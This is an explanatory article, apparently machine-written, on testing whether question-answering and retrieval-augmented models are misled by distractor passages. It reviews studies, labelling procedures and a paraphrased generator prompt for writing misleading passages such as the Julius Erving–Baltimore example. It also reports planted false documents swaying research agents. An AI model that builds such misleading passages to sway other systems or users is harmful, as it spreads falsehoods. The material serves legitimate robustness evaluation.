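# Testing whether question-answering models ignore generated misleading passages

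## What the test asks and where it came from

A distractor test measures whether a question-answering model keeps to its answer when the prompt also contains a passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. Researchers call such a passage a distractor. (In multiple-choice exams, the word means a wrong option.) The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a prompt. Many services built on these models run a search before answering and add the results to the prompt, and those results often include distractors.

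Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, give the example of the question "In what city was Julius Erving born?" Erving is a retired American basketball player, and the answer on record is New York City. The tester first asks the question alone and notes the reply, then asks it again with a short paragraph in the prompt about a memorable game Erving played in Baltimore and how fondly the city's fans recall it. The paragraph is a distractor, with no bearing on where he was born. The model has ignored it if it still answers New York City and has been misled if it now answers Baltimore. Testers count replies of "not sure" separately.

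The question about Julius Erving's birthplace comes from PopQA, a collection of 14,000 questions derived from triples, which are facts stored as subject, relation and object. The triple here is Julius Erving, place of birth, New York City. Wu and colleagues replaced New York City with Baltimore and had a language model write a paragraph tying Erving to Baltimore, the target wrong answer. The tested model's memory answer is the one it gives with no passages in the prompt, and the test checks whether the model switches from that answer to the target wrong answer. Because a memory answer can itself be false, a switch shows that the passage influenced the model, but not necessarily that the model gave up a correct answer.

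A harder version of the test puts a gold passage, one that contains the correct answer and supports it, in the prompt next to the distractor. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". Their gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. Their distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* but called its link to the song a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly with a less misleading distractor about other Willie Nelson songs in other films.

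### Memory, passages and search

A language model's knowledge is fixed in its parameters once training ends. That knowledge can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and it does not include a client's files or yesterday's news. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the default in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. A RAG system splits a collection of documents into chunks and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, a retriever selects the chunks that seem relevant, and the language model answers using both the question and the chunks. In newer agent systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and how often, but a retriever still supplies the chunks.

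Retrievers come in two main kinds. The older kind matches words exactly; BM25, the best-known method, is cheap and still strong, but it misses a passage that puts the same thing in other words. Dense retrievers get round this by turning texts into vectors, long lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) introduced Contriever, the dense retriever that Wu and colleagues used. A single encoder f processes the question q and the document d separately, and the similarity score is the dot product of the two results:

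s(q, d) = f(q) · f(d)

Encoding questions and documents separately makes the method practical, because the system can compute the document vectors once and store them. A network that read each question and document together would have to process the whole collection again for every question. The drawback is that the score is a single number for how close the two vectors are, and no step in the calculation checks whether the document answers the question.

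Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured which features of a document raise the score a retriever gives it. They took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked every stated fact, and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. Retrievers scored short documents higher than long ones with the same evidence. They also gave higher scores to documents that presented the evidence early, repeated the name in the question, or spelled the name exactly as the question did. The researchers then paired documents that had such features but lacked the answer with documents that contained it. For the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title and said the game had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of sentences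 about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 8% of cases. Few real documents put a fact in the middle of unrelated text, so this is closer to a worst case than to an error rate for ordinary search, but it does show how little the presence of the answer affects the score.

Another bias comes from the knowledge in the language model on which a retriever is built. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared a sentence that stated the relation in the question with one that stated a different relation but named the answer the underlying model predicted. The more strongly the model predicted that answer, the more the retriever's score shifted towards the sentence with the wrong relation. This held for all eight retrievers tested, though the correlations were modest (0.13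 to 0.30) and the test used single sentences made from templates rather than full passages. The Baltimore paragraph relies on a similar error, because it names the right person and a city but states the wrong relation between them.

Amiraz and colleagues found that, among passages that did not answer the question, those from stronger retrievers distracted models more, as did those that ranked higher. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, further increased the distraction among the top five. They argue that whatever misleads the search system into ranking an irrelevant passage highly also tends to mislead the reader model.

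Search engineers use the term "hard negative" for an irrelevant passage that closely resembles a relevant one. They first collected hard negatives to train retrievers to make finer distinctions. Later works have used them to test models, including *MUDDLE* (2026), which tests how models read whole documents among look-alikes. A hard negative need not contain anything false. In *MisleadQA* (2026), by Wang, Chu and colleagues, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 may come with a correct statement of the wage a year later.

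### History: sentences, paragraphs and sums

The method is older than today's language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. The best system then scored 84.7 on F1, a measure of word overlap between the given and the correct answer that runs to 100, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that the systems were matching words. Their procedure, AddSent, left the paragraph and the question alone and added one sentence at the end, in four steps:

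1. Alter the question so that it asks something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Join the two by rule into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers repair the grammar, and have others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

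AddSent then tried each surviving sentence on the model and kept the most damaging one. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75 to 36. A milder variant, which added a randomly chosen approved sentence without testing it on the model, still lowered the average to about 47. Human scores on the milder variant fell only from 92.6 to 89.2, so the sentences were not confusing in themselves. For the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

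The researchers also retrained a model on such examples, which raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers, the same model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to reject fake answers it had seen in training. Any distractor test built from a fixed recipe carries the risk that a model will learn the recipe.

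Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, moved from sentences to whole paragraphs. They used HotpotQA, whose multi-hop questions require the reader to combine facts from two articles. One question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. One article names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives the city, Mumbai. But if only one of the ten paragraphs supplied mentions a headquarters, a model can find the answer by looking for that word, without identifying the company. Jiang and Bansal found such shortcuts in 26 of the 50 questions they sampled.

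Their procedure, AddDoc, removes the shortcut by making an altered copy of the paragraph that contains the answer. It replaces the answer with a similar word, such as Mumbai with Delhi. This change alone would place Tata's headquarters in Delhi and contradict the original paragraph, so AddDoc also replaces the company's name with a random article title. The result describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian IT firm with its headquarters in Delhi. Since a random title would stand out, AddDoc also adds a genuine paragraph with the same title. With four altered copies for each answer paragraph, a standard model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. The researchers read 50 of the altered examples and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

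The third precursor, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), brought the idea to large language models, using grade-school arithmetic problems instead of passages. The researchers chose 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In a problem about how many more fairground tickets Jeanne needs, the extra sentence might say how far Jeanne's neighbour rides to the bus station each day. They used templates to vary the topic, the names and the size of the numbers, which gave a set of 58,052 examples called GSM-IC.

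Shi and colleagues measured both the share of altered problems a model solved and the share of original problems it solved under every inserted sentence they tried. With a common prompt that shows the model a worked solution, an OpenAI model of the time solved 95 of the 100 original problems and 72.4% of the altered versions, but only 6 of the 100 under every insertion. The best of the basic prompts, which has the model break a problem into smaller ones, raised that 6 to 18. Adding an irrelevant sentence to that prompt's worked example raised it to 28, and taking a majority vote over twenty attempts with the basic version raised it to 45. Accuracy with the common prompt was 80.7% when the inserted sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic, and sentences that reused a character's name lowered accuracy more than those that introduced someone new. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025),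 in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a successor with tighter control over the insertions and found that later models were still sensitive to them.

### Why researchers began to write the passages

When the test moved to RAG, researchers took irrelevant passages from the document collection itself, which was the easiest source. They chose passages at random, from low in the search results, or from the top after removing any that contained the answer. Wu and colleagues objected that a good retrieval system may well filter out much of this material before the model sees it, so a model can pass such a test and still fail in use. They generated passages meant to get past this filter. Contriever scored the ones closest to the question about as high as the top Wikipedia result. This checked the passages against only one retriever, which had also supplied their raw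 material, and a different one might rank them differently.

Another reason to generate misleading passages is that existing ones can be scarce. Amiraz and colleagues point out that there may be no hard negative in a small collection or on a niche topic that a single document covers. Sometimes one exists but the retriever does not return it. A tester who relies on search alone then has no hard cases for some questions.

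Generating a misleading passage also lets researchers choose the error, whereas a found passage suggests whatever wrong answer it happens to contain, if any. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the subject, the target wrong answer and the kind of connection to draw (an incidental link, a shared trait or an invented anecdote). Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, judged AddDoc's isolated paragraphs too weak for large language models, so they had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that lead step by step to a false conclusion. Word swaps also limit how plausible a passage can be. AddDoc's false twin names an IT firm after a racing circuit and places Delhi in the state of Maharashtra, an error that a model with some knowledge of geography could detect. Choosing the wrong answer in advance also makes scoring easier. If a model changes its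 answer from New York City to Baltimore after being given a paragraph written to suggest Baltimore, the paragraph very likely caused the change.

Search is still useful, though. When Amiraz and colleagues compared sources question by question, a standard retriever with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method. Another method did better for about 48% of the questions, and most of these other methods generated passages. Retrieved passages are also closer to what a working system will encounter. Amiraz and colleagues used both retrieved and generated passages.

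## Deciding what counts as irrelevant

A changed answer counts against a model only if the passage gave no good reason for the change. The tester therefore has to decide before the test which passages are irrelevant to the question, and researchers define irrelevance differently. For example, the sentence "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore" is false, and a model that repeats it gives a wrong answer, but it counts as a distractor under one common definition and not under another.

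### Definitions of relevance

Wu and colleagues call a passage relevant if it leads to or entails an exact answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The Baltimore sentence is relevant because it answers the question, so it cannot be one of their distractors. The rule also applies to text from the tested model. When asked to answer from memory and give some background, a model wrote a short biography that has Erving born in East Meadow, a suburb on Long Island. That differs from the answer on record, but it is still a birthplace, and Wu and colleagues class such accounts as relevant once they pass a series of checks. They call a passage irrelevant if it cannot support any possible answer but contains names that may distract the model.

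Amiraz and colleagues define a passage as relevant if it contains the correct answer, or part of it, and gives useful context for the question. In practice, they removed every passage that included the correct answer word for word, or that an entailment model classified as supporting it, and treated the rest as irrelevant. This filter would keep "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore" because the sentence does not mention New York City, the correct answer. It would also discard a paragraph about a game Erving played in New York City, although the paragraph has nothing to do with his birth. Keeping the false birthplace is the more serious mistake because it changes what the test measures, while discarding the paragraph loses a usable passage.

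There is a case for the looser rule, because an engineer who wants to know how often bad passages spoil answers may not care whether a passage was false or merely beside the point. The generated passages of Amiraz and colleagues mostly avoid flat assertions, so outright false answers would probably come from retrieved passages, though the definition does not exclude them from either source.

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, sort documents into three classes. A relevant document contains the correct answer or directly supports it. A distracting document closely resembles the question but gives no such support, and a random document does not resemble the question. For a question about who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, their distracting document mentions the festival and the year but not Jimi Hendrix. The instructions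 they gave GPT-5 for sorting the documents are broader than this example. They count a document as distracting if it contradicts the correct answer, contains misleading facts, or merely discusses something named in the question. With one distracting document in the prompt, Gemma3-27B gave wrong answers to 29.7% of the trivia questions it could answer unaided. This figure does not distinguish errors caused by false statements in the document from errors caused by misreading true ones.

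*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) instead defines a distracting passage by its effect, as one that misguides the model in generating the correct answer. This suits the paper's aim of training a retriever to leave such passages out. In a test of whether models ignore distractors, the definition would be circular, because every distractor would already have misled the model. Each model would also have its own set of distractors.

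In search research, relevance often means only that a document is about the query's topic. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) compared this kind of relevance with usefulness, or whether adding the document improved the model's output. The correlation was positive but small, and it shrank as more documents were added to the prompt. A tester therefore cannot tell from a document's topic alone whether it will be useful to the model.

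### The Greece example

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Llama See, Llama Do* that relevance is too broad a concept for this work. They list four sentences that might precede the question of which continent Greece is on. None contains the information needed to answer correctly, so all four are irrelevant under a definition based on the correct answer. The table shows how three of the definitions above would classify them.

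| Sentence before the question | Wu and colleagues | Amiraz and colleagues | Yeh and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi is a football player | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Random |
| Japan is in Asia | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Distracting |
| Greece is in Asia | Relevant | Irrelevant | Distracting |
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Random |

The sentence about Messi is true and unrelated to Greece or continents. It contains no possible answer to the question, so if adding it changes a model's answer, the mere presence of extra text caused the change. The nonsense sentence is Noam Chomsky's example of a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless, so it makes no claim that could be true or false. Testers can use both sentences as controls.

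"Japan is in Asia" is also true, but it names a continent. A model that answers "Asia" has mistaken a fact about Japan for a fact about Greece. "Greece is in Asia" answers the question, but falsely. Someone who knew no geography would be right to reply "Asia" after reading it, while someone who knew the answer would have to choose between the sentence and their own knowledge. A tester would learn little about any of these abilities from an average over all four sentences.

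A false passage can be relevant or irrelevant to a question. Niu and colleagues also used false context sentences, such as "Japan is in Africa", before asking about Greece. That sentence doesn't conflict with anything the model needs to know about Greece. They contrast this with research on knowledge conflict, where the false statement and the question concern the same thing. If the prompt gives Moscow as Germany's capital, a question about Germany's capital creates a conflict, but a question about Nigeria's capital does not.

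### What a passage does with the wrong answer

A more useful way to sort passages is by how they treat the target wrong answer. For Erving and Baltimore there are four possibilities:

- The passage states the wrong answer: "Erving was born in Baltimore."
- It suggests the answer without stating it, as the paragraph about his memorable game in the city does.
- It mentions the answer under negation or doubt, by calling a Baltimore birth a common misconception or by writing that he "may have been" born there.
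- It merely shares the topic, for instance by describing Erving's style of play without mentioning Baltimore.

A passage can both share the question's topic and contain an answer for the model to copy. Amiraz and colleagues generated passages in a "related topic" category, among others, and their example for the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born gives the birth date of his son Robert. A model could copy that date, just as it could copy the continent from "Japan is in Asia".

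A model that repeats a wrong answer stated in a passage has read the passage correctly and recognised that it answers the question. Its mistake, if it made one, was to rely on the source, which is often what users of a RAG system want it to do. Wang and colleagues tried instructing models to answer only from applicable context and not to correct it from outside knowledge. When the only passage is a false statement about exactly what the question asks, a model that follows this instruction must give the wrong answer.

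The other three kinds of passage work differently. Even if everything in the paragraph about Erving's game in Baltimore were true, it would not follow that he was born there, so accepting the paragraph as true is not enough to lead a model to answer "Baltimore". The model must also wrongly treat the paragraph as evidence of his birthplace, and distractor tests are meant to detect that error.

By contrast, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents trust misleading documents that are highly relevant to their task. The agents search the web over many steps and write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, in the style of a paper, news story, blog or post, and under the name of a more or less authoritative institution. They kept only documents that five separate models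 with search access had all judged misleading. Adding one such document to what an agent could retrieve raised the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. The researchers counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion as their own, not those that merely quoted or refuted it. The institution's authority and the document's style both affected the rate, as one would expect if the agents were weighing sources.

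Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on the same questions, using true statements about the wrong case and false statements about the case in question. For the question about California's minimum wage in 2015, one statement correctly gives the 2016 figure and the other falsely gives that figure for 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer. On questions that six open models had answered correctly unaided, the models gave that wrong answer 29.3% of the time when shown only the true statement and 75.4% of the time when shown only the false one. Adding a gold passage reduced the rates to 0.9% and 21.0%.

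The remaining gap makes sense, because a correct figure for 2016 is consistent with the gold passage, while a false figure for 2015 contradicts it, so the model has to choose between the passages. But the two misleading statements differ both in truth and in the case they describe, so falsehood alone does not explain the gap. One model, OLMo-2-13B, was misled by the true statements almost as often as by the false ones, and without it the 29.3% drops to about 21%. Even so, a test that mixed the two kinds of passage would mostly measure how the models respond to false statements.

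### Sufficient context as a criterion

The tester still needs a way to decide whether a passage answers the question, and can use the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A context is sufficient exactly when its information yields at least one plausible answer to the question. A plausible answer is the right sort of answer, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace, but it need not be true.

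This is close to Wu and colleagues' definition but more exact. Unlike an entailment check, which tests whether the text supports a particular answer, sufficient context requires only that the text provide some answer, so the tester can check for it without knowing the correct one. Of the four sentences in the Greece example, only "Greece is in Asia" is sufficient.

The definition also covers unstated connections. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the sentence "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to conclude that Bob was born there, though it is a natural guess. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The same reasoning applies to a passage that compares Erving to Charles Bonaparte, a lawyer and politician born in Baltimore. Comparing their dedication to their work leaves Erving's birthplace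 open, unless the passage adds that the two men were born in the same city.

A passage can strongly suggest an answer without proving it. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Joren and colleagues accept the text as sufficient once it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, because France is then almost certain. The difference between hinting at an answer and giving it is therefore partly a matter of degree, and two careful people may disagree about a passage. A model can do much of the sorting. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

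The criterion needs two adjustments for a distractor test. Joren and colleagues apply it to the whole prompt and count contradictory text as insufficient. A prompt that contains both a gold passage and "Erving was born in Baltimore" may therefore fail the criterion even though each passage answers the question, so the tester should first judge each passage alone. The second adjustment is for passages that deny the correct answer without offering another, such as "Erving was not born in New York City." Such a passage is insufficient context because no birthplace follows from it, but it is false and can still mislead a model, as a passage with a wrong answer can.

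Passages can also give an answer without asserting it. A sentence about Erving's "return to Baltimore, the city of his birth" is mainly about a visit, but it takes the false birthplace for granted. Linguists call this a presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) gives the example "As you know, global warming is a hoax" and cites research in which presuppositions were often more persuasive than direct assertions. A tester should label the Erving sentence as a stated wrong answer, because anyone who accepts it must also accept the false birthplace.

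### Anecdotes, hints and helpful text

An invented anecdote with no bearing on the answer belongs among the distractors, even though it is false and may look like misinformation. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the organisers of a charity event in Baltimore present Erving with an object connected to Bonaparte. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a model that believed the story would still learn nothing about where Erving was born. Wang and colleagues left out passages that are both false and irrelevant, and say they would need them to separate the two factors. Such a distractor should carry a note that its content is invented, because otherwise a tester cannot tell whether models react differently to invented connections and real ones.

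Hints are harder to classify as irrelevant, because some of them are evidence. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about Iran, each with a true statement chosen to suggest a wrong option. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. She was Swiss, but the Farsi hint states that he married a German student in 1931 and omits that this was his second marriage. Another asks which province has the larger share of saffron cultivation, and the hint names the province where saffron originated. A reader with no other information would have some reason to choose Germany, or that province. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across nine models when the hint was present, but models had to pick one of four options, so following the hint may have been the best guess for a model that did not know the answer.

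Conversational norms give a further reason to take hints seriously. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers follow a maxim of relation, which is to be relevant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that when someone deliberately communicates something, the listener can presume it is worth the effort of understanding. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes both principles. On this view, someone who puts a paragraph about Baltimore next to a question about Erving's birthplace implies that the two are connected.

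Psychologists have asked whether this presumption explains the dilution effect, in which uninformative details weaken the influence of informative ones on people's judgements. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless argued that it does in part. They gave participants good or bad news about a product and found that adding uninformative details weakened the news's influence. Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* and found weak support, if any, for their explanation. The presumption of relevance is a sensible account of what a reader may infer, but it is not an established explanation of why irrelevant details sway people, let alone models.

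It also applies less well to RAG, where a search system selects the passages by similarity score and no speaker vouches for them. The instructions in the prompt also matter a great deal. Shafiei and colleagues introduced their hints with the words "Here is a piece of information", and used the same words for explanations that supported the correct answer. To measure distraction, Amiraz and colleagues told the model to answer from the passage and to abstain if the passage did not contain an answer. Following a hint is more clearly an error under those instructions.

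Text that does not answer a question can also improve the answer. Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top responses included "love" and "football". When they first gave it a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top responses shifted to Spanish, because the added sentence made clear what kind of answer was expected. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. They attribute most of this to the models' existing knowledge, but some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that models could answer without any passages. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the text resolved an ambiguity or supplied missing information. If a test includes vague questions, this benefit can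 hide some of the harm that irrelevant text causes. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by writing the date, place or person into each question.

### A procedure for labelling a passage

These distinctions lead to a sequence of checks that a person or a model can carry out on each passage.

1. Make sure the question has a single correct answer at a stated level of detail. Write down that answer and the target wrong answer. If a question allows several answers, such as one about a person's occupations, a second answer may not be wrong at all.
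2. Read the passage alone and suppose that everything in it is true. If the correct answer follows, label it a gold passage. If it supplies only part of the support, leave it out of the test.
3. If a wrong answer follows, label the passage misinformation and score it in a separate test of trust. This includes answers that the passage presupposes or makes almost certain.
4. If no answer follows, set the passage beside the correct answer. If the two cannot both be true, label it misinformation as well. This catches passages that only deny the correct answer.
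5. Label what remains by its treatment of the target wrong answer: suggested, mentioned under negation or doubt, or absent. If the wrong answer is absent and the passage does not share the question's topic either, keep it as an unrelated control.
6. Record separately whether the content is true or invented, and whether a reader with no other knowledge would have reason to prefer the wrong answer. Mark such passages as strong hints and report their results separately.
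7. If the prompt will hold several passages, repeat steps 2 to 4 on the distractors taken together. One passage may place Erving's birth in the same city as Bonaparte's and another may name that city, so that the pair gives an answer that neither gives alone.

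## Generating linkage, shared-characteristic and anecdote passages

A distractor needs a subject, a target wrong answer and a pretext for mentioning the two together. Wu and colleagues take the subject and the wrong answer from triples and Wikipedia passages, and use GPT-4 Turbo to supply the pretext. They produce five passages for each question. Two consist of Wikipedia text, and GPT-4 Turbo writes the other three, each connecting the subject to the wrong answer in a different way.

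### Choosing the wrong answer

The questions come from two similar collections, PopQA and EntityQuestions. PopQA covers 16 relations, such as place of birth, father, director and capital. Wu and colleagues took 17 further relations from EntityQuestions, including founder, company headquarters and place of study, and drew 1,500 questions at random for each of the 17. A fixed template for each relation turns a triple into a question.

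The target wrong answer then comes out of a search:

1. For every question, Contriever retrieves the ten Wikipedia passages with the highest similarity scores.
2. The researchers pool the passages retrieved for all questions with the same relation, in this case all the questions about a place of birth.
3. They score the pooled passages against the question about Erving and look for the highest-scoring one that contains a different subject and the answer for that subject.
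4. The passage they find concerns Charles Joseph Bonaparte, who was born in Baltimore. Bonaparte becomes the second subject and Baltimore the target wrong answer.

Choosing both subjects from the same relation ensures that the wrong answer is of the right type, such as a city when the question asks for a city. However, the procedure does not ensure that the two subjects make a sensible pair. A basketball player and a lawyer with little in common, for example, give the generator little material for a passage.

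In three other examples from Wu and colleagues, the two subjects share part of a name. The entomologist Alfred Jefferis Turner is paired with the banker and botanist Dawson Turner, the film *The Man* with *The Best Man*, and Åkerö Castle in Sweden with Gripenberg Castle. This may be due to retrievers' bias toward exact word matches, which Fayyaz and colleagues found. A model that confuses two similar names can give the wrong answer without drawing any inference from the passage, so a tester should flag such pairs and look at their results separately.

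### The two Wikipedia passages

The unrelated passage is the one that supplied the second subject. For Erving, it describes Bonaparte's townhouse in north Baltimore and his country estate outside the city. It opens with the end of a speech to some young ladies about a degree, because splitting Wikipedia into chunks cut the speech in two. The passage contains the target wrong answer but mentions neither Erving nor basketball.

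The partially related passage has two paragraphs. The first comes from the ten passages retrieved for the question and must name the subject but not the correct answer. For Erving, it covers his marriage, nine children, date of birth and style of play. The second is the introduction to the Wikipedia article on the target wrong answer, in this case Baltimore, and gives the city's population and its rank among American cities. Both names appear in the prompt, but no sentence connects them, so a model that answers "Baltimore" has made the connection itself.

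Requiring the first paragraph to omit the correct answer works only if the check catches the answer when it is worded differently. A search for "New York City", for example, would miss it in a paragraph that says Erving was born in East Meadow.

### What each generated type asserts

Wu and colleagues call the three generated passages related information. The table sets out what each one contains in the Erving example.

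| Type | What the passage asserts | The false step it invites | What is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading linkage | Erving played a memorable game in Baltimore, and fans there still recall it | A city with ties to Erving is the city where he was born | The details of the game, and perhaps the game itself |
| Common characteristics | Erving and Bonaparte were both dedicated to excellence, and Bonaparte was born in Baltimore | What is true of Bonaparte is also true of Erving | Little that anyone could check, since the likeness is so vague |
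| Fictional anecdote | At a charity event in Baltimore, Erving received an object connected with Bonaparte, who was born there | Either of the two above | The event and the gift |

Writing the passages as triples makes their differences clearer. The question is (Erving, place of birth, ?). A misleading linkage passage gives (Erving, played a game in, Baltimore), which has the right subject but the wrong relation, so a model is misled only if it overlooks the relation. A common characteristics passage gives (Bonaparte, place of birth, Baltimore), which has the right relation but is about the wrong person. It compares the two men only to bring them into the same paragraph, where "born in Baltimore", the phrase a careless reader would be looking for, appears a few words from Erving's name.

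The fictional anecdote contains both errors. It puts Erving in Baltimore, mentions a birth there, and closes by referring to the significance of Bonaparte's birthplace. A model might fail on it because of either error, so the other two passage types are more useful for finding out which error a model is prone to. Testers can use the anecdote to check whether the two cues together mislead more often than each does alone.

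A passage's type does not reliably indicate how much of it is true. The prompt uses "identify" for the connection between Erving and Baltimore and "create" for the anecdote, which suggests that the connection should be real and the anecdote invented. But it gives GPT-4 Turbo no source about Erving's career. When the subject is an obscure village or a minor film, a model asked to identify a connection with an unrelated name may well make one up. Only Bonaparte's birthplace has a source, since it comes from a triple.

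By contrast, Shafiei and colleagues allowed only true statements. Their annotators checked each item against Wikipedia, rewrote weak hints and dropped questions for which they could find no suitable hint, while reducing 2,250 generated questions to a final 1,000. Inventing anecdotes loses fewer questions and takes less labour, because an anecdote can be made up for almost any pair of names.

### The prompt

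One prompt produces all three passages. It tells GPT-4 Turbo that it is composing a question-and-answer scenario, gives it the question, and asks for three distinct paragraphs that subtly mislead or distract from the actual answer. The paragraphs must strongly connect Erving with Baltimore. The prompt then sets out the three tasks:

- Find common characteristics or a connection between Erving and Bonaparte, and mention that Bonaparte was born in Baltimore.
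- Identify a connection between Erving and Baltimore.
- Create an anecdote involving both men, and again mention Bonaparte's birthplace.

The model also may not "claim or hint" that Erving was, or was not, born in Baltimore, and it should return "null" if a paragraph is too hard to write. Without the null option, it would write something for every pair, and the easiest way to connect a person with a city is to say the person comes from there.

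The prompt never gives the correct answer, which should make the generator less likely to mention New York City, even to deny that it is the answer. But the prompt also cannot tell the generator to leave the answer out. Erving played for the New York Nets, and a paragraph about his career could easily mention New York. Most later prompts supply the answer and restrict what the generator does with it. Amiraz and colleagues' prompts list the correct answers and forbid them. The prompt for topically related passages in *NOVA* (2026) rules out any information that could lead to the correct answer or to an alternative one, and *Lost in the Noise* (2026) forbids anything that would alter the correct answer or make a different one correct.

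Leaving out the answer also removes a clue to which subject the question means. In the example about the screenwriter of *The Man*, the tested model's own account describes a 2005 comedy, while GPT-4 Turbo's distractors discuss a political drama from the 1960s. If the tested model changes its answer after reading the distractors, it may be answering about the other film, which would be a sensible reading of the prompt. Adding a short description of the subject, such as a film's year or a person's profession, to both the question and the generation prompt would prevent this.

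### Misleading without hinting

The instructions conflict. A paragraph that strongly connects Erving with Baltimore is already a hint in the ordinary sense, so if GPT-4 Turbo took the ban on hints literally, it would have to return "null" every time. In practice, the ban has to allow a passage to mention the wrong answer and connect the subject to it in some way, while excluding any evidence about the relation in the question. For a birthplace question, that rules out statements about where the person grew up, where the family lived, or which city claims the person as its own.

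GPT-4 Turbo's passages did not always stay within even this narrower limit. For the question of who founded Åkerö Castle, the correct answer is Carl Gustaf Tessin and the target wrong answer is Carl Gustaf Wrangel, for whom Gripenberg Castle was built. The linkage passage describes Wrangel's role in developing many castles across Sweden and likens his influence to those visible in Åkerö's design. This comes close to crediting him with the building and would give a reader who knew nothing else reason to name him, so the passage counts as a strong hint.

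The common-characteristics passage for the same castle has a less obvious fault. It praises Åkerö and Gripenberg as fine examples of seventeenth-century Swedish architecture. But a Wikipedia passage that Wu and colleagues include in the same prompt says that Tessin bought the estate in 1748, had the old buildings demolished and built a new house in the 1750s. If the present castle dated from the seventeenth century, Tessin could not have founded it. The generator apparently added the date to strengthen the resemblance, and so contradicted the correct answer without mentioning it. Invented background detail therefore needs as much care as the sentence that names the wrong answer.

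A passage can also suggest that the wrong answer is wrong. One distractor for *The Man* says that the film shares the political preoccupations of the novelist Gore Vidal, the target wrong answer, but that *The Best Man* is the one that truly reflects his style. That is a mild reason to think he did not write *The Man*. The words "was/was not" in the prompt forbid this too. This restriction is useful because a distractor that argues against its own wrong answer makes the test easier.

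An instruction that lists the forbidden content for each relation would be more workable than one that bans hints in general. For "founded by", for example, the generator would have to avoid any statement about who commissioned, designed or paid for the building, or when it was built. Writing these lists for 33 relations is tedious but only has to be done once.

### Comparing similarity scores

Wu and colleagues scored every passage against its question with Contriever. Scores rose from unrelated to partially related to related passages, with the related ones about level with the top Wikipedia result. They also recorded which of the three generated types scored highest for each question:

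| Type | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading linkage | 37% | 40% |
| Common characteristics | 26% | 29% |
| Fictional anecdote | 37% | 31% |

No type dominates, which is some evidence that all three are worth generating. The main test shows the model only the highest-scoring of the three passages for each question, so the published rates for related information average over the types in roughly these proportions. These rates cannot show which type misleads most. Grouping the answers by type would not give a fair comparison either, because each type would have a different set of questions. Comparing the types requires showing the model all three passages, one at a time, for every question.

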